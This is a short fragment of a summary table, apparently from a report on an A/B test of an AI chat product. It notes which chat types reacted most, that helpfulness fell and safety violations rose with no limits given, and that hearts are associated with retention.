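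| Who reacted most | Users in role-play, relationship support and companionship chats |
| Guardrails, with limits set in advance | Helpfulness fell and safety violations rose; no limits or intervals given |
| Dates and duration | Not given |
| Lasting effects | Hearts associated with retention; no retention result from the A/B test |
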